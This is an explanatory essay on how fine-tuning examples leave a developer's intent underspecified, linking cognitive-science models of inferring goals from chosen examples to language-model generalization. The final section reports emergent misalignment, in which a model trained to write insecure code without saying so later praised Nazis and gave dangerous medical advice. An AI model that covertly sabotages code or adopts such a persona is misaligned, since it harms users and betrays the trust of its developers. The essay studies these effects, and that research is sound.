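# Fine-tuning data as implicit communication about what the developer wants

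## Why examples alone do not say what the developer wants

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen by a developer. Each example pairs a request with the kind of response the developer wants. Companies fine-tune models to give them a house style, for example, or to teach them when to refuse. The examples show what to do in the cases they cover, but they rarely come with a reason, and the finished model will receive many requests that none of them covers. The way it behaves on those requests is called generalization. Researchers have begun to ask whether generalization depends on the examples alone, or whether models behave as if they had also inferred what the developer wanted, as people do when somebody picks examples for them.

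Suppose a shop wants an AI system to answer its customers. A developer collects 1,000 conversations in which a customer asks about a refund and gets a correct, polite, two-sentence answer, then fine-tunes a model only on these. The model now answers refund questions in two sentences, as it should. Then a customer asks how to install a router.

The 1,000 conversations do not settle what the developer wants. The developer may want brevity only about refunds, because the policy is simple and most customers just need a yes or a no. The developer may want brevity always, because customers read the answers on their phones. Or the company may be curt, giving customers as little as it can get away with, and want its assistant to do the same. Every conversation in the data fits all three readings, but they imply different answers when a customer asks about something other than refunds.

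| New question | Be brief about refunds | Be brief always | This company is curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return a lamp I have opened? | Two sentences | Two sentences | Two sentences |
| How do I install the router I bought? | Every step, at whatever length that takes | Two sentences with the gist | "See the manual." |
| My father has died. How do I close his account? | Condolences, then the whole procedure | Two sentences, one of them kind | The name of the form |

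If every customer in the data happens to quote an order number, the examples also fit the rule "be brief when you see an order number." The developer knows which rule they intended, so they may never notice that the examples fit others.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries about something very like the case of the curt company. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith discuss the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They write that if training made a model follow this rule even where it did the person no good, the model might generalize to being the kind of entity that would rather cover itself than help. That trait would show up on every topic, not only emotional ones.

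### How a developer trains a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model gets the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a conversation on a web forum, and learns to predict what comes next (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). To do that well, it has to learn a good deal about the world. For example, predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a customer's question about a refund, a base model may produce an answer, or a message from a second customer with the same complaint.

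The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. For a set of requests $x_i$ with responses $y_i$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the $i$-th response. The model assigns each token a probability based on the request and the preceding part of the response. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.99 adds about 0.01. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

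Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to the developer's own pairs, normally counting only the response tokens. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, sets the minimum at ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones, so the shop's 1,000 is generous. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the developer rewards some and penalises others, based on human ratings or, in areas like mathematics and code, an automatic check. A reward doesn't show the reason either. A high score for a two-sentence refund answer is equally consistent with the curt company and with customers reading on phone screens.

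The formula has no term for the purpose behind $y_i$. The purpose can still affect the result if the request side, $x_i$, contains it, or if the model has already learned in pre-training what sort of purpose tends to lie behind text like this. The natural place to state it is the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and tell the model how to behave. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises developers to take the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning and repeat them in every training example. According to the guide, a developer who cuts them to save money may need more examples, because then "the model has to learn entirely through demonstration", as the shop's model does.

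### Many models fit the same examples

Machine learning has a name for the trouble with the refund data, and it is older than chat assistants. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, consider a training procedure that takes in data from some distribution $P$ and returns a predictor $f$ with a low expected loss on that distribution:

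$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same $R_P$. The equation $a + b = 10$ is underspecified in the same way. It has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, and solving it more carefully won't reveal which one somebody had in mind. For the shop, $P$ is refund conversations. A model that is brief only about refunds and a model that is brief about everything have the same expected loss on $P$, because $P$ contains no conversations about routers.

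D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a better-known failure, in which the wrong predictor fits the training data better than the right one. Their example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink improved predictions on the training images, so a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse. In the refund case, the model the developer wants has low loss on the data, but so do many others, and nothing in the procedure selects it over them.

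The standard check, testing on held-out data, does not help either. OpenAI's guide tells developers to set aside part of the data before training and test on it afterwards. This is a good way to find out whether a model has learned to answer refund questions, but the held-out data is just more refund conversations, and the curt assistant does perfectly on those. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are inputs designed to test a specific expectation about the model's behaviour. The question about routers and the bereaved son's message would both qualify, but somebody has to think of such tests first, and the data may give no hint of what to test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies collections of request-response pairs that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in other situations,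 in ways a person reading the pairs would not expect.

Another thousand refund conversations would not make the developer's intent any clearer. A few hundred router questions with long, patient answers would rule out "be brief always" and be strong evidence against the idea that the company is curt. They would not distinguish "be brief about refunds" from "be brief whenever the customer wants money", though an example with a complaint about a double charge would. Each new kind of example resolves one ambiguity, and the developer has to notice the ambiguity first. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal for the data that turns a base model into an assistant. Such data shows that a behaviour should occur but seldom shows exactly when it should and shouldn't. Developers assemble the data in chunks, each with its own purpose, and a chunk can have accidental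 features that its makers never noticed. If the requests in a coding dataset use unusually formal vocabulary, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

Examples leave wider gaps when they are meant to teach values, because a value is supposed to apply to nearly everything. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a deliberately silly example of chat transcripts in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The assistant might have these preferences because it values things that are affordable and easy to get, because it favours American culture, or because it just likes certain cheeses. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on examples of good conduct often fails for this reason, especially when the developer hopes to teach a complex principle.

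Training still returns only one of the models that would fit the examples, so something else determines which one. Chance may play a part, for instance through the random order of the examples. The model the developer started from also plays a part. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning data can generalize differently from different points in a single pre-training run. The starting model is the more interesting factor here because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes a great deal about why people do things.

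### Evidence and communication

A set of examples could tell a learner about somebody's purpose in two ways, which the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished in *Meaning* (1957). If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and nobody meant anything by the spots. When three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, the conductor means that by them and may be wrong.

Communication, on Grice's account of this second kind of meaning, is an attempt to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that attempt. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he doesn't want the detective to recognise that intention. Being open about the intention is not quite enough either. Grice imagines showing a husband a photograph of his wife with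 another man. The husband would draw the same conclusion if he found the photograph by accident, so recognising why Grice showed it to him adds little. A drawing of the same scene would tell him something only if he took Grice to be informing him and not doodling.

Training data can be evidence of what people want without being communication. Suppose the 1,000 conversations are everything the shop's refund desk wrote last spring, and the clerks were brief because they had forty customers an hour. Nobody wrote those answers for a learner, yet they are evidence about the clerks and about what the shop tolerates, just as spots are evidence of measles. Anything that tends to accompany a purpose is evidence of it: the length of the answers, their tone, a scrap of an internal memo left in by accident. Now suppose instead that the developer read 50,000 conversations on every subject and picked these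 1,000 to make a point. The conversations are still evidence, but the selection is also communication, because the developer is relying on the learner to infer why these were chosen.

A learner who asks that question can also learn from what is missing. The developer had router conversations available and left them out, which is odd if the developer wanted brief answers on every topic. But if the data is just the refund desk's archive, their absence isn't evidence of what the developer wants, because router questions went to another desk.

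Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, draw a related distinction between doing a task and showing someone how to do it. A cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken, but when she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure the beginner sees her do it. The same is true of examples of a concept. Random draws with replacement from a finite stock of even numbers are equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. But the first set teaches the concept badly, because a beginner would conclude that "even number" means the number two. A good teacher picks examples that fit the concept and rule out other interpretations.

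By that standard, the shop's developer has taught badly whichever rule was intended. If the rule was "be brief always", the examples should have covered a range of subjects, and a thousand refund conversations are as repetitive as {2, 2, 2}. They also teach "be brief about refunds" poorly, because they lack the obvious contrast of a few long answers about something else. A learner who assumed a skilled teacher would find that the examples didn't clearly fit either rule, and might reasonably conclude that nobody was teaching with much care.

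### What would count as either

Both ideas predict how a fine-tuned model will respond to new requests. Researchers can test these predictions by keeping the trained responses fixed and changing what surrounds them.

If a model infers nothing about anyone's purpose from the data, changing the apparent purpose should matter only if it changes which new requests resemble the old ones. For example, one version of the data could add a line to every refund conversation saying that the customer is on a phone with a tiny screen, and another could add a line saying that the clerk is rushing to finish a shift. Such a model should answer the router question the same way after training on either version, as long as the question comes without such a line.

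A model that treats data as evidence should respond to the difference. Tiny screens are a good reason for the clerk to answer briefly, so they should make it less likely that the company is curt. The rushed shift explains the short answers without any reference to refunds, so it should make it less likely that the developer wants brevity only for refunds. These explanations should count whether or not anyone meant the model to notice them. A forgotten memo should carry as much weight as an equally believable notice addressed to the model.

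For fine-tuning data to count as communication, the developer's choice of examples has to affect what the model learns. Suppose two models are trained on the same 1,000 refund questions with short answers. One is told that the data is the refund desk's complete archive, and the other that the developer selected it from conversations on all subjects to show the model how to answer. Only the second description is evidence that other subjects, such as routers, were left out on purpose, so the second model should limit its short answers more closely to refunds. This difference should disappear if the second model is also told that the developer picked the conversations by alphabetical order of surname.

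Fine-tuning examples can be both evidence and communication. A deliberate choice of examples is a fact about the world, so a learner can treat it as evidence, as learners do in formal models of how people learn from teachers. An experiment that changes the stated purpose of the examples and finds a change in behaviour therefore supports the evidence view first. Supporting the communication view as well requires an experiment that varies who chose the examples and for whom.

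A harder objection comes from Grice, who held that recognising a speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause a response. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a request to blush, and Grice denies that the grunt means anything. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by arithmetic, and the model has no opportunity to decline, so anyone who accepts Grice's full definition may well say that fine-tuning cannot be communication. Experiments can test the weaker claim that models generalize as they would if they had recognised an intention. However, rival accounts of fine-tuning predict some of the same behaviour without assuming that the model infers an intention.

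The data is also evidence about two different people, the clerk who wrote the answers and the developer who chose them. Marks and colleagues propose that training on a response makes a model's assistant character more like whoever would have given that response, which here means the clerk. A model could learn to imitate the clerk accurately, as rushed and a little cold, without learning what the developer wanted.

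## How people infer intentions from chosen examples

A new clerk who received the shop's 1,000 refund conversations would copy their style, but she would also wonder why every answer was so short and why nobody had given her anything about routers. She would answer her first router question based on her best guess at the reasons. Psychologists have built mathematical models of this kind of guessing and tested them on adults, preschoolers and babies. The simplest models describe a person watching somebody act. Others include a speaker choosing words for a listener, or a teacher choosing examples for a learner, which is closer to what a developer does with training data.

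### From actions to goals

A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Most people can explain this at once. Perhaps she changed her mind, or perhaps she has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, argue that observers reach such explanations by running their own understanding of planning backwards. Planning goes from a goal to actions that would achieve it efficiently. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible:

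$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in these surroundings. The second is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person did anything. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so an observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, take the most efficient route to what they want.

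To test the formula, the researchers showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a solid wall forced the alien to go the long way round to reach either A or B. In others, the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to B. When the alien ignored the gap and went round, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for B than when it took the same steps around a solid wall.

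Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and an alien heading for A goes round the wall 90% of the time. If the wall is solid, an alien heading for B also goes round it 90% of the time, so the detour leaves the probability of B at 50%. If the wall has a gap and an alien heading for B goes round only 20% of the time, the same detour lowers the probability of B to 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or 18%. An action is evidence of a goal only to the extent that the person could have done something else. A clerk with forty customers an hour has to keep her answers short, so they are weak evidence of what she would like to do.

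The best version of the model, which allows the alien to change its goal along the way, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. This is not conclusive, because a much cruder rule, that the alien wants whichever goal it last moved towards, scored 0.96. The two made different predictions on a small set of trials with a gap in the wall, where the last step was equally good for A and B. Viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, while the crude rule rated them about equal. People therefore seem to take the whole path and the unused short cut into account, though most of the trials could not have shown this.

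### From words to meanings

A speaker in Grice's sense is trying to tell her listener something, and she can rely on him to ask why she chose these words and not others. If a colleague reports that some of the lamps arrived intact, the listener concludes that some did not. "Some" would still be literally true if every lamp had survived, but then the colleague would have said "all". In work after *Meaning*, Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers try to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs.

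Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, made this assumption precise enough to calculate with. Researchers now call the approach Rational Speech Acts. It begins with an imaginary literal listener, who knows what words mean and nothing else. If $|w|$ is the number of objects that a word $w$ fits, this listener spreads the probability evenly over them:

$$L_0(o \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1/|w| & \text{if } w \text{ is true of object } o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

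The speaker has an object in mind and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it:

$$S(w \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid w) - D(w)]\big)$$

Here $D(w)$ is the effort of saying the word, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the best one. If all words take the same effort and $\alpha = 1$, the chance of choosing a true word is proportional to $1/|w|$. The pragmatic listener, finally, reasons backwards from the word to the object:

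$$L_1(o \mid w) \propto S(w \mid o)\,P(o)$$

This is inverse planning again, with a word as the action and an object as the goal.

Imagine that a speaker may use only one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of these objects and "circle" fits one, so a speaker who means the circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
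|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A literal listener who hears "blue" can only guess at random between the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener who thinks all three objects equally likely beforehand compares 1/2 with 1/3 in the first column and gives the square a probability of 60%, because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available. With $\alpha = 4$, which describes a much more careful speaker, the probability rises to 89%. A different prior can reverse the conclusion. If $\alpha$ is 1 again and the circle is twice as likely as the square to come up in conversation, the listener should guess the circle, with a probability of 57%.

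Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group was told only that the speaker had used a word the group did not know, and their bets on the object served as the prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about words and 0.99 with the bets about objects. Many of those bets were easy. In the example above, for instance, "circle" can mean only one object. Without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation for bets about objects was still 0.87. The researchers had to measure the prior because the model did not predict it.

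Real speakers want things besides informing people. Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked people what a speaker would say about somebody's disappointing cake, among other things. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, summarise the result: people who tried to be both honest and kind chose indirect phrases, such as calling a terrible cake "not amazing". In the extended model, the speaker gives weight $\phi$ to being informative and $1 - \phi$ to being kind, and the listener infers this weight together with the state of the cake, $s$, from the utterance $u$:

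$$L_1(s, \phi \mid u) \propto S(u \mid s, \phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

A single remark is then evidence about both the cake and the speaker. Similarly, the short refund answers are evidence about how complicated the refund policy is and how much the writer cared about the customer.

### Who picked the examples

Suppose someone shows a learner three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep", without saying whether the word means "Dalmatian" or "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) treat this as a problem of weighing possible meanings against the examples. Say there are 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and the learner starts out thinking "dog" is nine times as likely as "Dalmatian". How much the three examples should change her beliefs depends on how they were chosen.

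Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out two standard assumptions. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. Any particular Dalmatian then has a 1 in 10 chance of being the next example if the word means "Dalmatian", and a 1 in 100 chance if it means "dog". With three examples, and the possibility of picking the same dog twice, the odds become:

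$$\frac{P(\text{Dalmatian} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{dog} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/100)^3} \times \frac{1}{9} = 1000 \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 111$$

The learner should now be 99% sure that "fep" means "Dalmatian". She would have been 53% sure after one example and 92% sure after two. Under the size principle, a meaning that covers $|h|$ things gives $n$ examples a likelihood of $1/|h|^n$, so smaller meanings that fit the examples quickly gain probability relative to larger ones. Frank and Goodman show in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) that the speaker in the reference game also follows this principle, by preferring words that fit fewer objects.

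Under weak sampling, the examples appear for reasons unrelated to the word, and someone labels them afterwards. For example, three Dalmatians happen to walk past, the learner asks whether the word applies to each one, and the answer is yes each time. The dogs would have been just as likely to walk past if the word had meant "dog", so the likelihoods are equal. The learner therefore can't use the same three labeled dogs to tell which meaning is right, and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

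The same arithmetic applies to the shop. If refunds make up half of the shop's conversations, and the developer drew the 1,000 examples at random from all conversations where answers should be brief, then drawing only refund conversations favours "be brief about refunds" over "be brief always" by a factor of $2^{1000}$. If the developer took the examples only from the refund desk's archive, the factor is 1.

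In another 2007 paper, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people's inferences depend on who chose the examples. Lewis and Frank (2016) describe the experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and repeat it five times. In the original, some participants had a teacher who knew what a new word meant and pointed out three objects it applied to, all of the same narrow type. Others saw one such object and chose two more to ask about. The researchers compared participants who ended up with the same kind of evidence, three objects of one narrow type with the same label. Those with a teacher tended to restrict the word to that type, while those who chose two of the objects themselves more often extended it to the broader category.

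The original effect was very large, at 1.49 standard deviations for adults, but it came from 14 people, and the margin of error ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank recruited nearly 1,200 people over their five attempts. All five effects pointed in the same direction, though only the last two were statistically significant. Combining them with the original results gave an estimate of 0.53, so who picks the examples does matter to people, but about a third as much as the first experiment suggested.

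The teacher's knowledge may be enough to produce this difference, without any wish to be helpful. A process that selected only Dalmatians, at random, would satisfy strong sampling without intending to help anyone. *The Diversity Effect in Inductive Reasoning Depends on Sampling Assumptions* notes that some researchers describe such experiments as comparing strong with weak sampling, while others describe them as comparing helpful with random choice, and that the distinction doesn't matter for some inferences. It matters a good deal, however, for whether training data can work as communication.

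Babies can apparently notice, without being told, that somebody has been selective. In an experiment by Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), 15-month-olds watched an adult take three blue balls out of a box and squeeze each one to make it squeak. The adult then handed them a yellow ball. When three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of the babies squeezed the yellow one to try to make it squeak. When three quarters were yellow, only 33% did (recounted in Davis and Marcus, 2014, *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*).

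Drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly blue box could easily happen by chance, with a probability of about 42%. For a mostly yellow box, the probability is under 2%, so the adult was probably choosing blue balls on purpose, and a likely reason is that the yellow ones don't squeak. The babies had to know what was in the box to draw this conclusion. Similarly, a learner that sees 1,000 refund conversations can treat the absence of conversations about routers as a sign of deliberate selection only if it has some idea what else customers ask about.

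### Learning from a teacher

A good teacher does better than pick at random from the right category. Shafto and colleagues describe a teacher who chooses data $d$ to make the learner believe the correct hypothesis $h$, and a learner who knows that this is how the teacher chooses:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

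Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what the learner should conclude, then work out what a teacher who knew that would pick, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the shop's developer can show only short answers and must choose between a dataset about refunds and one on mixed topics. If the rule is "be brief about refunds", only the refund dataset fits. If it is "be brief always", both do. The learner thinks the two rules equally likely and receives the refund dataset. If a developer who wanted brevity everywhere would pick either dataset with equal probability, the learner should give "be brief about refunds" a probability of 2/3. But with $\alpha = 1$, that developer would favour the mixed dataset, which leaves the learner in no doubt, and choose it three times out of four.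 A learner who knows this raises the probability to 4/5. Further rounds of each side reasoning about the other raise it to 6/7, 8/9 and so on towards certainty, as the learner infers more from the absence of other topics.

People do choose examples in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues asked students to teach the position of a rectangle on a screen by marking points inside or outside it. The students strongly favoured the corners for inside points and put nearly all outside points close to the edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points in the corners. Learners without a teacher did not, but they had picked their own points, so they also had different evidence.

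A second experiment varied the examples separately from what people were told about their source. The researchers invented an object called a widget, a box with a line in it, and made 27 cards, most of them showing lines of medium length. They asked 28 students to choose three cards to teach somebody what widgets look like. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one, whereas a random draw would mostly produce medium lines. Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated whether boxes with lines of other lengths could be widgets. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. Whichever cards they saw, they were told either that a teacher had chosen them or that they were a random sample.

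People who read that a teacher had chosen the cards generalized more narrowly than people who read that the cards were random, regardless of how the cards had actually been chosen. Every card was a real widget in both stories, so the difference must come from what people believed about the chooser's purpose, not from a difference between strong and weak sampling. Of the experiments on adults, this is the closest to training two models on the same refund data while giving each a different account of who selected it and why.

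Teaching by demonstration works similarly. Ho and colleagues, who distinguish showing from doing, had people cross a small grid where tiles of some colours were safe and others lost them points. People playing for themselves took an efficient route to the goal, but those whose reward depended on what a partner learned from watching took detours to show which colours were safe. An observer who didn't know that the person was demonstrating would conclude from the detour that they liked walking on those tiles.

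Learners who treat a teacher's silence as information can be misled when the teacher has left something out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child her own face in a hidden mirror. An adult told one group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. She did the same for a second group, but then remembered that she had to go and write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children could then play with the toy for as long as they liked to find out how it worked.

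| Before playing, the child saw | Time playing | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full demonstration of the squeak | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| The same, cut short | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.3 |
| The squeak set off by accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who were given a complete lesson on the toy found the fewest other functions. They could infer that a helpful adult who knew of other functions would have shown them. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because it had the same friendly words and the same squeak, and lacked only the assurance that the adult had finished. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. This suggests that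 the inference depends on the intended audience as well as on who chose the example, since an adult already knows different things and a lesson that is complete for her may leave out what a child needs.

*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites earlier findings that a teacher can pass on knowledge through open-ended questions without discouraging children from exploring further. A teacher can also say what a demonstration is for. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copy the pointless steps in a procedure more faithfully when the teacher presents them as how "we" do it than as how one particular woman always does it. The children watch the same actions either way, but only the "we" wording gives them reason to think the steps are a custom they should follow.

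### Whether people really calculate this

A model can predict what people conclude without describing how they reach that conclusion. Shafto and colleagues say this about their own equations, and allow that people may reach the answer without explicitly reasoning about what the teacher thinks the learner thinks. For example, a preschooler might have learned to assume that when adults stop explaining something, they have nothing left to explain. She would then behave as the equations predict in all four versions of the toy experiment without needing a theory of teaching.

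Some findings fit poorly even with this more modest reading. The size principle gives three Dalmatians the same weight whether the learner sees them together or one after another. Yet Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that people narrowed the meaning of a word after three similar examples only when they saw the examples at the same time. They attribute this to attention and memory, since people can easily compare three spotted dogs side by side and notice the spots. In Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game, some learners saw one point inside the rectangle and one outside without having first taken a turn as teacher. They tended to draw rectangles with the inside point away from the corners, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

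Whoever applies the formulas must also decide which goals to consider. Baker and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people watched an alien's whole path and then judged what it had wanted at an earlier moment. Inverse planning with a single fixed goal correlated with their answers at only 0.57. When the modellers allowed goals to change along the way, the correlation was 0.95. Both versions apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they make different assumptions about which goals people consider. An alien in a maze has only a few possible goals. A person reading the shop's refund conversations could think of dozens of motives, and the formula doesn't specify which ones to include.

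A further difficulty is that equations for two people reasoning about each other typically have many solutions, as *The Paradox of Social Interaction* points out. For example, if everyone used a nod to mean no and a shake of the head to mean yes, speakers and listeners would still understand one another perfectly. Something else has to explain how two people settle on the same solution. Shafto and colleagues deal with this by starting their calculation from random sampling. In conversation, the ordinary meanings of words provide the starting point. A developer and a language model would need some comparable starting point before the model could infer much from a choice of examples.

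Lewis and Frank argue more generally that results in psychology nearly always have both a social explanation and a non-social one. When an experimenter shows a small child a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and asks for the "dax", the child usually hands over the gadget. The child may have reasoned that anyone who wanted the cup would have said "cup". Or the child may just assume that each thing has one name, without thinking about the speaker at all.

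## What it would mean for a fine-tuned model to infer an intention

Fine-tuned models pose the same puzzle as the child who hands over the gadget. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that some of the same researchers had discovered earlier. A model trained to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training (fine-tuning on one small kind of task). The model behaved as if it had drawn a conclusion about somebody from the flawed code. To test that idea, we need to decide whom the conclusion is about and what else could produce the same behaviour.

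### The character, the user and the developer

Suppose that in one training example a user asks for a function to store uploaded photographs, and the response supplies one that lets anybody on the server overwrite the files, without saying so. A reader might wonder what sort of programmer would write this, and suspect malice, ignorance or a joke. The reader might also wonder what the user wanted, presumably a function that works safely, or why a developer put this exchange in a training set. Perhaps the developer wants an assistant that sabotages people's work, or is studying sabotage, or bought the data from a contractor and never looked at it.

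Any of these answers can change while the others stay the same. If the user asks for a flawed function to show to a class, the programmer looks helpful, but it is no clearer why a developer would want thousands of such exchanges. If a memo explains that a security company collected the examples to test a program that detects flaws, the developer's choice makes sense, but the programmer who hid the flaw looks as suspicious as before.

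Users change from one conversation to the next, so what the model infers about a particular user matters mainly for what it implies about the programmer. The programmer's character and the developer's purpose could both carry over to every later conversation, but they may call for different behaviour. In the shop example, the clerk was rushed and cold, but the developer may have cared only about length.

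### Becoming the sort of character who would say it

Marks and colleagues focus on the character. In their account, the persona selection model, a persona is a character with stable traits that a language model can enact. To continue a story well, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. On this account, a model learns to enact many such characters in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally interact with.

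For a request $x$ and a trained response $y$, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" They predict that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who hides flaws in other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm in other ways. The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

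The request changes what the response reveals. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play. The first child learns to bully and the second learns to act, even though they may do and say nearly the same things.

None of this requires the model to infer anything about the developer. The nearest equivalent in Marks and colleagues' account is an implied author. They consider that a model might simulate a whole story around the Assistant, as well as the Assistant itself, and that the plot might lead the character to do things it never planned. An author has reasons for choosing one scene over another, as a developer has reasons for choosing examples. But Marks and colleagues raise this as a possible source of unwelcome behaviour, and do not suggest that the model works out what the company training it wants.

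An argument from an AI safety forum comes closer to that. On this account, fine-tuning data that contradicts what a model learned earlier about good behaviour signals that somebody now wants a different stance, and the model adopts the corresponding role on every subject to stay consistent. The evidence offered is that the resulting misbehaviour is coherent across subjects, that as few as 120 good examples can undo it, and that some models mention a change of persona in their written reasoning. These observations also fit a switch between characters the model already knows, so they support the persona selection model equally well. They don't show that the model represents anyone as wanting the switch.

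### How a request explains away flawed code

The school play is a case of explaining away: when one cause accounts for an observation, the observation becomes weaker evidence for other causes. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the character is malicious and $B$ that it is benign. After $n$ examples that are independent once the character is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

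$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, M)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of malice is 0.01. When nobody has asked for insecure code, a malicious character writes it with probability 0.5, and a benign character writes it by mistake with probability 0.005. Each insecure response then multiplies the odds of malice by 100. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one example raises the probability of malice to about 0.50 and a second raises it to 0.99.

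Suppose the user asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, and either character would supply it 90% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the probability of malice stays at 1% however many such examples follow. But if the user wants the flaw in order to rob a neighbour, a benign character might comply only 5% of the time and a malicious one 90%, so a single example raises the probability of malice to about 15%.

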